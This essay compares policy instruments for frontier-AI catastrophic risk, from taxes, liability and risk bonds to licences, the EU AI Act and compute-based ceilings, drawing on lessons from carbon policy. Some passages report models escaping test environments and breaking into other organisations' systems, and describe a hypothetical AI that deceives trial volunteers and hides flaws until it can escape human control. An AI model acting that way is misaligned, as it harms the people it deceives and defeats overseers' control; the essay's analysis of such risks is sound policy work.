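Most AI taxes now under discussion have little to do with catastrophe. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on data centres' electricity use, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend research into a percentage surcharge on tokens sold to final consumers, intended to protect public revenue and living standards if AI replaces workers. The surcharge would not apply to a developer that trained a dangerous model and kept it for its own use.

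For the largest risks, Faivre and Cen suggest a tax on unusually high profits, because it would fall on the companies that gain most from very large models. But a careful company and a reckless one with the same profits would pay the same amount, so the tax would raise money without making either safer. The government could charge less for models that score well on public safety tests, though companies might then learn to pass the tests without reducing the risk. It could also tax large training runs directly, but companies would probably restructure to stay below the size limit. A tax on all training could discourage the extra training that adapts a model to a particular job.

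Bornstein and Bedi mention a design that links the charge more closely to safety. A developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. This would reward caution, but any deposit a company could afford would be tiny compared with the damage from a catastrophe.

The practical case for taxes is stronger. In the United States, a tax can pass by simple majority through budget reconciliation, as the IRA did, but most new safety rules cannot. Tax authorities already have auditors, and even small companies know how to file a return. Faivre and Cen therefore expect that a government could introduce a tax sooner than build a new inspectorate.

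Critics object that nobody knows the right rate, because estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are speculative. Companies will pay the tax and carry on if the rate is too low, and may move abroad or give up useful work if it is too high. Faivre and Cen answer that even a tax below the ideal rate raises money for oversight, and that taxes should complement other rules. This is a good argument for a tax as a source of revenue, but in making it they give up much of the claim that a tax would deter dangerous projects.

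### Liability for near misses

Under liability, a court decides what the developer owes after harm occurs, so the government does not have to set a rate in advance. Ordinary American negligence law requires the victim to prove that the developer neglected an established precaution that would have prevented the injury. In the 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that this standard is too weak for AI. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that ran all the usual tests would probably escape liability, even if it knew they were inadequate.

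Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to AI developers, as they already do to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. A developer would pay for the harm its system caused, however careful it had been. Developers know more about their models than any regulator does, and strict liability would give them a financial reason to act on that knowledge. Weil expects it to slow innovation only when the expected harm comes close to the benefits, which is when society should want developers to slow down.

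Strict liability does not work for the largest harms. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and even in a smaller disaster, a company that would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion has no financial reason to care whether the damage is $100 billion or $1 trillion. Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a much larger risk.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate those patients. But the accident also shows that the developer released a system that deceives people even though nobody wanted it to. A more capable system with the same flaw might hide it until it could escape human control. The court would therefore also make the developer pay for having created that risk.

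The punitive damages needed for each near miss depend on how many near misses occur per catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, and developers can expect 1,000 near misses per catastrophe. Damages of $1 billion for each near miss would cover the full expected cost. If there are only ten near misses per catastrophe, the damages for each would have to be $100 billion, which is probably more than a company could pay or insure.

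The proposal therefore fails if dangerous systems give little warning, and a system that hides its flaws would give the least. Recent incidents show that some warnings do occur. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. But we can't tell from these cases how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval for new models.

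Courts would also have to estimate the cost of a disaster that did not happen. Weil asks safety researchers to develop methods for this, and regulators would need similar estimates to decide how much insurance developers must carry.

### Insurance and AI risk bonds

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay some of the cost of accidents in advance. An insurer that expects to pay for a developer's mistakes has reason to examine the developer's models and charge more if the safeguards are poor. Victims could also collect compensation from the insurer if the developer went bankrupt. But insurers need some idea of how likely a loss is and how large it could be, and AI companies already struggle to buy enough cover for large-scale harms.

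AI risk bonds would raise the money from investors, much as catastrophe bonds do for insurers that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer sells a bond that defines the event that would trigger a payout, such as a system breaking its safety policy and causing a certain amount of harm. An independent account holds the investors' money. If the event happens, victims receive some or all of that money without a long lawsuit. Otherwise, investors get it back with interest.

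The interest rate then acts as a price on the developer's risk. Suppose investors can earn 4% safely and care only about their average return. They will ask for about 6.1% if they see a 2% chance of losing everything in a year, and about 9.5% if they see a 5% chance. On a $100 million bond, the riskier developer would pay over $3 million more a year. Developers could lower their rate by making their systems safer, and usually also by disclosing more about them, since investors who know less have to allow for worse outcomes.

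But investors may be unable to judge these risks when even the developers cannot predict how their systems will behave. A developer could also define the trigger so narrowly that the bond would rarely pay out. Supporters reply that investors would rely on independent auditors and demand more interest when a trigger was vague or too narrow. The auditors could certify that a developer manages risk well, but they could not predict what its model will do.

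A bond also can't pay out more than investors have put in, so to cover $1 trillion of damage, investors would have to set aside $1 trillion. Supporters of risk bonds mostly have in mind the failures of today's systems, and the bonds are better suited to those than to catastrophes.

### Licences, evaluations and hazard ceilings

A tax, a liability rule or a bond lets a developer go ahead if it is willing to pay, whereas a prescriptive rule can stop it. Under a licensing system, a company would need a regulator's approval to release a powerful model, and perhaps even to train one, much as drug companies need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new medicine. The company would have to provide the evidence that its model was safe.

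Governments could instead require evaluations and audits but not approval. Developers would have to test, for example, whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and let outsiders check the results. This costs less than licensing and gives regulators information they lack, but a bad result does not automatically prevent the model's release.

A hazard ceiling sets the highest risk the government will accept. For example, a regulator might forbid releasing any model that evaluators think has more than a one-in-100,000 chance per year of causing mass deaths. As with a performance standard, the developer could choose how to get below that level. The strictest rule under discussion is an international agreement to stop developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until somebody knows how to build it safely. Its supporters concede that it would hurt the industry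 and financial markets, but they think a race to build superintelligence would be worse.

The case for prescriptive rules is strongest when the harm would be irreversible. No payment can make up for human extinction, so society has to prevent it. A ceiling can do that without anyone putting a price on the loss. Weitzman's warning about relying on prices when damage jumps at a threshold also applies.

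Weil objects that regulators don't know what to require. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, so a developer could follow every rule and still release a dangerous model. Weil thinks the only rule that could ensure safety is a global ban on models above a certain level of capability. He adds that strict rules and capped liability together almost entirely stifled nuclear power in the United States, although it is much safer than coal.

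Supporters of licensing can reply that a regulator doesn't need to know how to make a model safe, because it can ask the developer for evidence and refuse a licence if the evidence is weak. That answers the objection about knowledge, but it makes the nuclear comparison more worrying, because a cautious regulator might never find the evidence good enough. A numerical ceiling also requires evaluators to distinguish a risk of one in 100,000 from one in 1,000, and the probability of a rare catastrophe is very hard to estimate in advance.

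Bornstein and Bedi describe a compromise that Ball proposed in 2025. AI companies could volunteer for safety certification by private bodies under government supervision, and in return they would be protected from lawsuits when people misuse their products. Specialists would write the detailed requirements. But the protection would remove some of the liability that Weil relies on, so the requirements would have to be strict enough to make up for that loss.

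### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires evaluations and reporting rather than licences. Companies that offer the most advanced models must take measures against risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Act sets no numerical limit on any of these risks.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office starts by demanding documents and can evaluate the model if these don't settle the matter. The Commission's *Article 92* explains that the office may appoint outside experts and demand access to the source code. Under the Commission's *Article 93*, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk,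 the Commission can tell the company to reduce that risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore owe up to €1.2 billion. Unlike the damages Weil proposes, this limit depends on the size of the company, not the size of the danger. The power to take a very risky model off the market probably matters more than the fine.

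The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Critics doubt that it has enough staff to do much more. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers took effect (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the members of the European Parliament responsible for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

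The Commission can partly make up for its small staff by hiring outside experts. It has also opened channels for complaints from the public, businesses that build on AI models, and whistleblowers inside AI companies. These should help it learn of problems sooner, but it still depends on others to report them. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for some high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products until August 2028.

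### The White House Accord

The United States chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. It calls for four layers of checks on frontier models. Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks other systems. A separate internal team and then an outside auditor should check that the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board should oversee the process.

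The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also promised to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. By the same date they will "aim to" have board committees meet to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work.

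A company that misses one of the accord's deadlines or ignores its auditor breaks no law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Supporters can point out that the companies agreed to outside audits within weeks of a series of alarming incidents, whereas the EU took two years to start enforcing its law after passing it. The accord also mentions that governments might later turn its measures into law.

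Even without penalties, the accord could help other instruments. Compute permits, insurance and risk bonds all need independent evaluators, and the accord would give evaluators steady work from six large companies. But the companies choose and pay their own auditors, who therefore have a reason not to offend them.

### Public money for safety research

Governments can also pay for safety directly, which is the closest counterpart to green industrial policy. Suppose a new method for detecting deception in AI systems would cost $50 million to develop and save five companies $20 million each in expected damages, or $100 million in total. No single company would pay $50 million to save $20 million. A subsidy of a little over $30 million, on the condition that the results are shared, would make the research worthwhile for one of them. Weil, who otherwise relies on liability, accepts that developers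 will underinvest in this kind of research and suggests subsidies and prizes for major breakthroughs.

Public budgets are still small. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the 2026 budget year, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing frontier models. Bornstein and Bedi quote a price of $30,000 for a top Nvidia chip, so $10 million would buy about 330. They estimate that OpenAI needs at least 120,000 just to answer its users' questions.

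An AI tax could provide steadier funding than annual budgets, which depend on the priorities of each Congress. The fees on tobacco companies that help fund the FDA's regulation of tobacco are a precedent.

As with clean energy subsidies, the government may end up paying for work that would have happened anyway. AI companies and private donors already fund safety research, and a subsidised lab could shift its own money to making models more capable. Prizes reduce this risk because the government pays only for results and can choose problems that companies have neglected. But a subsidy doesn't oblige anyone to use what researchers discover. A developer competing with rivals may ignore a safety method that delays its next model, unless liability or a rule makes ignoring it expensive.

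## Where the carbon lessons hold for AI and where they fail

Several of these proposals borrow from climate policy, so the carbon record gives some idea of how they would work, but only where frontier AI resembles carbon dioxide. Christoph compares compute with carbon directly, and at least one economist has applied Weitzman's reasoning to AI. The comparisons of permit markets and politics rest more on inference from the carbon record than on studies of AI.

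### Compute as a measure of danger

A carbon price relies on the fact that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm to the climate whoever emits it, and that officials can calculate emissions from the fuel a company buys. Compute is also measurable, and Christoph considers it even easier to measure than emissions. But a unit of compute is less dangerous at a careful company than at a reckless one.

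According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some researchers favour legal thresholds based on compute, some reject them as a poor guide to risk, and others would combine them with better measures. Data on how people use a released model might track risk more closely, but governments would find it harder to collect.

The link between compute and danger also changes quickly, whereas a litre of diesel will release as much carbon dioxide in ten years as it does now. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a government limits training runs to just below what a dangerous model requires. Two years later, developers could train that model with a ninth of the compute at the slow rate, or one part in 3,600 at the fast rate. Carbon caps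 also shrink every year, but legislators choose the schedule, while a compute cap would have to keep up with a rate of progress that nobody controls.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that such thresholds ignore inference, the computing a model does when people use it. A developer can stay below the threshold by improving a smaller model or by giving a model more computing time for each answer. Barnett adds that a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train may need only a few to run. A cap on training therefore does not contain a dangerous model that already exists.

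Christoph's risk multiplier is meant to correct for differences between developers. Under California's fuel standard, officials score every fuel, and the multiplier would make compute permits resemble that system more than an ordinary carbon market.

Compute is more useful for deciding which developers to inspect. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes rules about what developers may do from rules about the process they must follow, such as a duty to register large models. When a compute threshold triggers registration, a mistake means a little paperwork for some company, whereas a mistake in a threshold for a ban can stop useful work or let a dangerous model through. Casper and colleagues think compute may be the only workable threshold until governments can evaluate models well. By the same reasoning, it is a poor basis for a tax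 meant to equal the harm.

In one respect AI is as easy to police as fossil fuels. A few thousand firms handle nearly all the carbon in American fuel, and Barnett notes that a small number of factories make virtually all the most advanced AI chips. A government could count chips as they leave the factory, much as it can tax coal at the mine.

### A threshold nobody can locate

Weitzman's rule favours a carbon tax over a cap because one year's emissions hardly change the stock of carbon in the atmosphere. If the tax turns out too low, the government can raise it later with little loss. The danger from AI may rise much more steeply. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models an 18-month period of rapid progress in which three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A government that set a tax on AI too low for those months might never get the chance to correct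 it.

If everyone knew where the danger began, a limit would clearly be better than a price. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and would happen once total frontier training passed some level. If that level lies between 148 and 152 units, the first 148 units are safe and each of the next four adds 25 percentage points of risk. The government should cap training at 148 units, because a tax set slightly too low could let developers train past 152.

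Nobody knows where the level lies. Suppose it could be anywhere between 100 and 200 units, with equal probability. Each unit in that range then adds one percentage point of risk, or $1 trillion of expected damage. Because every unit does the same expected harm, as with carbon dioxide, Weitzman's rule now favours a price. For the same reason, climate tipping points are only a weak argument for a cap.

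This doesn't make the tax a better choice in practice. No developer could pay $1 trillion a unit, so the correct tax would stop training at 100 units, just as a limit would. If legislators doubted the odds and set a rate companies could afford, training might continue through the whole range. Weitzman's rule is also based only on average losses, and most people would give up a lot to avoid an irrecoverable loss.

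Barnett also expects that governments may not be able to tell when they are about to lose the ability to restrain AI, and so recommends acting early. But in the example, a cautious limit of 100 units gives up an average of 50 units that would have been safe.

### Paying for a catastrophe in advance

Power companies pay for carbon as they emit it, in amounts they can afford, but liability for an AI catastrophe could come too late for anyone to collect. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes a similar point about regulation, arguing that judging a company after the event doesn't work when a single failure is irreversible.

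Charging for the risk in advance would avoid that problem, but the bill would still be too large. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the example of a government letting each leading company run a 1% risk per month of an existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the expected damage is $1 trillion a month for each company. Pigou's tax would equal that expected damage, so even a company that stayed within the limit could not afford it.

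The carbon lesson applies much better to AI's smaller harms, such as fraud or faulty medical advice. These happen often enough for courts and insurers to estimate their cost, and the company responsible usually survives to pay.

### A market with a handful of developers

Permit trading saves money when many firms have different costs and none is large enough to move the price. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, only five to ten American firms produce frontier AI systems. With so few firms, there are fewer useful trades to make, and each firm has more power over the price.

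It also gives the leader a reason to hoard permits. Suppose lab A has no use for another permit, while lab C could earn $30 million with one. In an ordinary carbon market, C would buy the permit. But if delaying C is worth $40 million to A, A will outbid C and leave the permit unused. A steelmaker has little reason to try this in the EU's carbon market, where there are far too many allowances to buy up. Hoarding would reduce the total amount of training, but it might keep the least careful company in front.

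The economists' argument that regulators lack information is also weaker when there are so few companies. No government can learn what it would cost each of millions of car owners to cut emissions, but it could place inspectors inside ten AI companies. The AI Futures Project proposes giving auditors as much access as employees have.

Such auditors would still struggle to tell research that makes models safer from research that makes them more capable, because most projects do some of both. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to devote a minimum share of compute to safety and publish nearly all the results. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The proposal is a prescriptive rule that works partly through incentives, like a tradable performance standard.

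### Risk ceilings and compute floors

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares two kinds of rule for slowing frontier AI. A risk ceiling caps the chance of catastrophe per month, and a company has to slow down enough to stay below it. Compute floors reserve minimum shares of a company's computing power for customers and for safety research, which leaves less for building stronger models.

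The regulator has to choose between a ceiling and a floor without knowing how much protection safety research provides. If the research proves weak, a ceiling keeps the danger fixed but lengthens the delay, while a floor keeps the development dates fixed but lets the danger grow. Gan likens this to Weitzman's choice between prices and quantities, because each rule fixes one outcome and leaves the other uncertain.

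In the model, a lab divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research. A catastrophe means the irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its hazard, or rate of occurrence per month, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ]e⁻ˢ,

where F is the capability of the lab's best model, Ḟ is how fast capability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of operating a model of that capability, which continues for as long as the model exists. The term k(F)Ḟ is the danger of moving to a stronger one. Going slower spreads the same steps over more months, so the second danger adds up to the same total while the first lasts longer. Delay makes people safer mainly if the lab uses the time to increase S.

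Gan takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project's example. In it, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The United States can delay for about 12 months before a rival catches up. Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month each.

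Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard from operation alone would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve it almost six times to reach the ceiling. If the lab put all its compute into safety, and research were as productive as the example implies, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. If research is less than 57% as productive as that, the task takes longer than 30 months, and no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

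Gan's main policy starts with a year in which the lab does only safety research. The lab's compute doubles every six months, so by the end of the year it has four times as much. It can then repeat the original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

The table compares versions of this policy. Productivity is relative to the level that the AI Futures Project's example implies.

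| Policy | Productivity needed to keep both the ceiling and the deadline | Chance of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling after 13 months at 100% | 75% at 100% | None |
| A year of safety research, then all spare compute to safety | 69% | 8% at 69%, or 2% at 100% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of compute to safety | 100% | 8% at 100% | 4.1% |
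| A year of safety research, then the usual 5% to safety | 108% | 9% at 100% | 4.7% |

The safest version reduces the risk from 75% to 8% even if research is only 69% as productive as expected, but it gives up 13% of five years of services. Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, which few companies or governments would accept. Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce the loss of services. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the expected level, it could keep both promises while giving up 4.1% of services.

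A ceiling without a deadline can cause very long delays. In Gan's comparison, it delays development by 12 months at full productivity, 25 months at half and 52 months at a quarter, by which time a rival would have overtaken the lab. The compute floors delay development by 12 months in every case. If safety research achieved nothing, the floors would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer.

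Gan doesn't put a money value on the risk, so we can't tell from the model which rule is better. A ceiling seems preferable if rivals also slow down, because the only harm from a long delay is then the loss of services. If rivals don't slow down, the fixed dates of a compute floor are more useful.

All these figures are based on forecasters' judgments, which the AI Futures Project offered only "for the sake of example". Gan cites much lower forecasts from one group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and from surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Lowering the danger and the ceiling together leaves the required productivity unchanged, so the main result does not depend on the 75% figure. Any government that promises both a tight ceiling and a short delay needs evidence that safety research works.

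The model also assumes that companies obey and that somebody can measure the hazard. The AI Futures Project accepts that risk assessments are subjective and that companies would pressure the assessors. Even if every company stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for 30 months, the combined chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

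### Safety subsidies and the activity they leave alone

Subsidies for wind power left coal plants free to run on still days. Gan's model includes a similar policy for AI, a "safety floor" that moves compute from customers to safety research and leaves capability research untouched. A government could get a similar result by paying for the extra safety work.

Under Gan's equations, raising the share of compute used for safety from 5% to 25% would make the lab gain safety knowledge about 1.6 times as fast. By the end of the 18 months, the hazard would be about 60% lower than it would otherwise have been. That is a large benefit, but the hazard would still be about nine times the ceiling because the lab would have built the same models on the same dates.

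Safety research could still do more good than a clean energy subsidy. A wind farm displaces coal only while it is generating power, whereas in Gan's model each month of safety research at the usual share reduces all later danger by 8.3%. This assumes that methods developed for today's models also work on stronger ones. If half the knowledge becomes useless as models get stronger, Gan's learn-first policy requires research to be much more productive.

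Subsidizing safety research also carries a risk that has no parallel in energy. The research can help developers build more capable models, whereas building a wind farm doesn't make coal plants more powerful. A subsidy that requires publication would share those improvements with every developer. Safety subsidies are therefore worth having alongside a limit but, like the IRA's tax credits, are a weak substitute for one.

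### Voters, companies and rival countries

Carbon prices have been most vulnerable when voters paid them at the petrol pump or in their heating bills, but a levy on frontier AI would fall first on a few very large companies. Public opinion also seems favourable. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 American adults in September, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said too slowly. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% said too quickly and 2% too slowly.

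That agreement matters because party conflict helped end the carbon prices in Australia and Canada. But the surveys are weak evidence of support for a tax. Many Americans who wanted action on climate change were willing to pay very little for it, and AI companies would pass some of the tax on to their customers, as Australian power companies did. Voters also have little confidence in the politicians who would design the tax. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

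Concern about electricity bills has weakened support for carbon prices, but it could build support for an AI tax. Faivre and Cen report that an Ohio utility told households to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A politician could present a tax on data centres as protection against higher bills. Such a tax would be easier to pass than one on dangerous models, but it would do much less to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

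The AI industry would have strong reasons to resist a levy. Casper and colleagues describe how tobacco and fossil fuel interests delayed regulation for years by insisting that the evidence was too weak to act on. They compare a 1990 argument against climate policy with a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a California AI safety bill, and both appeal to uncertainty in much the same way. Such arguments can serve an industry, but a call for more evidence isn't always dishonest, and estimates of AI risk are more speculative than measurements of warming.

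AI companies are also less united against regulation than coal companies were. ARI (2026), a policy framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation. Three states have passed laws on frontier AI safety. But companies that accept rules in general may still fight a particular tax. The federal government has also actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

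*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump's main reason for not slowing AI development is that China might gain an advantage. But about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

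Rivalry between countries is a greater obstacle for AI policy than for carbon policy. If a country cuts 100 tonnes of emissions and 50 move abroad, global emissions still fall by 50 tonnes. But if one country stops its companies from building a dangerous model and another country builds it anyway, the first may only have delayed the danger. A border charge, which can protect a steelmaker from foreign competitors that pay nothing for carbon, can't prevent harm from an AI catastrophe that begins abroad. Barnett concludes that lasting restraint requires countries to verify what the others are doing.

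A temporary slowdown by one country may still be possible. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. If so, slowing American companies would also slow their Chinese rivals. The estimate is a judgment, and a government that relied on it would have to notice in time if it was wrong.

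### A sceptical lesson from the Kyoto Protocol

The climate debate can also support the view that governments should do less. Broughel's *Rules for Robots* compares the argument over AI catastrophe with the 1990s argument over the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that set emissions targets for rich countries. Broughel wrote it in 2023 for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and adopts three questions from the institute's founder, Fred Smith: whether the danger is real, how large it is, and whether policy can reduce it at a reasonable cost.

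Only then should a government choose between prevention, meaning regulation, and resilience, meaning letting markets make society richer and better able to cope. Broughel sets out eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. Resilience is the better choice in four of them, and either could be better in the other four. Broughel therefore makes resilience the default, and adds that the United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol but roughly met its target anyway.

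Counting scenarios proves little, because it weights them equally regardless of how likely each one is. In the four that favour resilience, AGI is impossible, AGI is harmless, or no policy can achieve the desired outcome. Resilience also requires that some people survive the disaster.

The claim about Kyoto is weaker still. Broughel's only source is a blog post. The treaty would have required American emissions to average 7% below their 1990 level from 2008 to 2012, and they stayed above that level throughout. They fell after 2007, largely because of the recession and cheap shale gas. Similar luck can help countries that start late on climate change make up some of the lost ground, but it would not help after an AI catastrophe.

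Broughel accepts that strict controls make sense when harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. This narrows the disagreement with supporters of limits to how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

Two of Broughel's warnings have more force. A pause that binds only careful developers could help reckless ones. And when a handful of companies dominate an industry, they can shape its rules to keep competitors out. Broughel prefers market-based instruments to direct controls and mentions tradable permits for computing power as one possibility, but the same few companies would dominate that market too.
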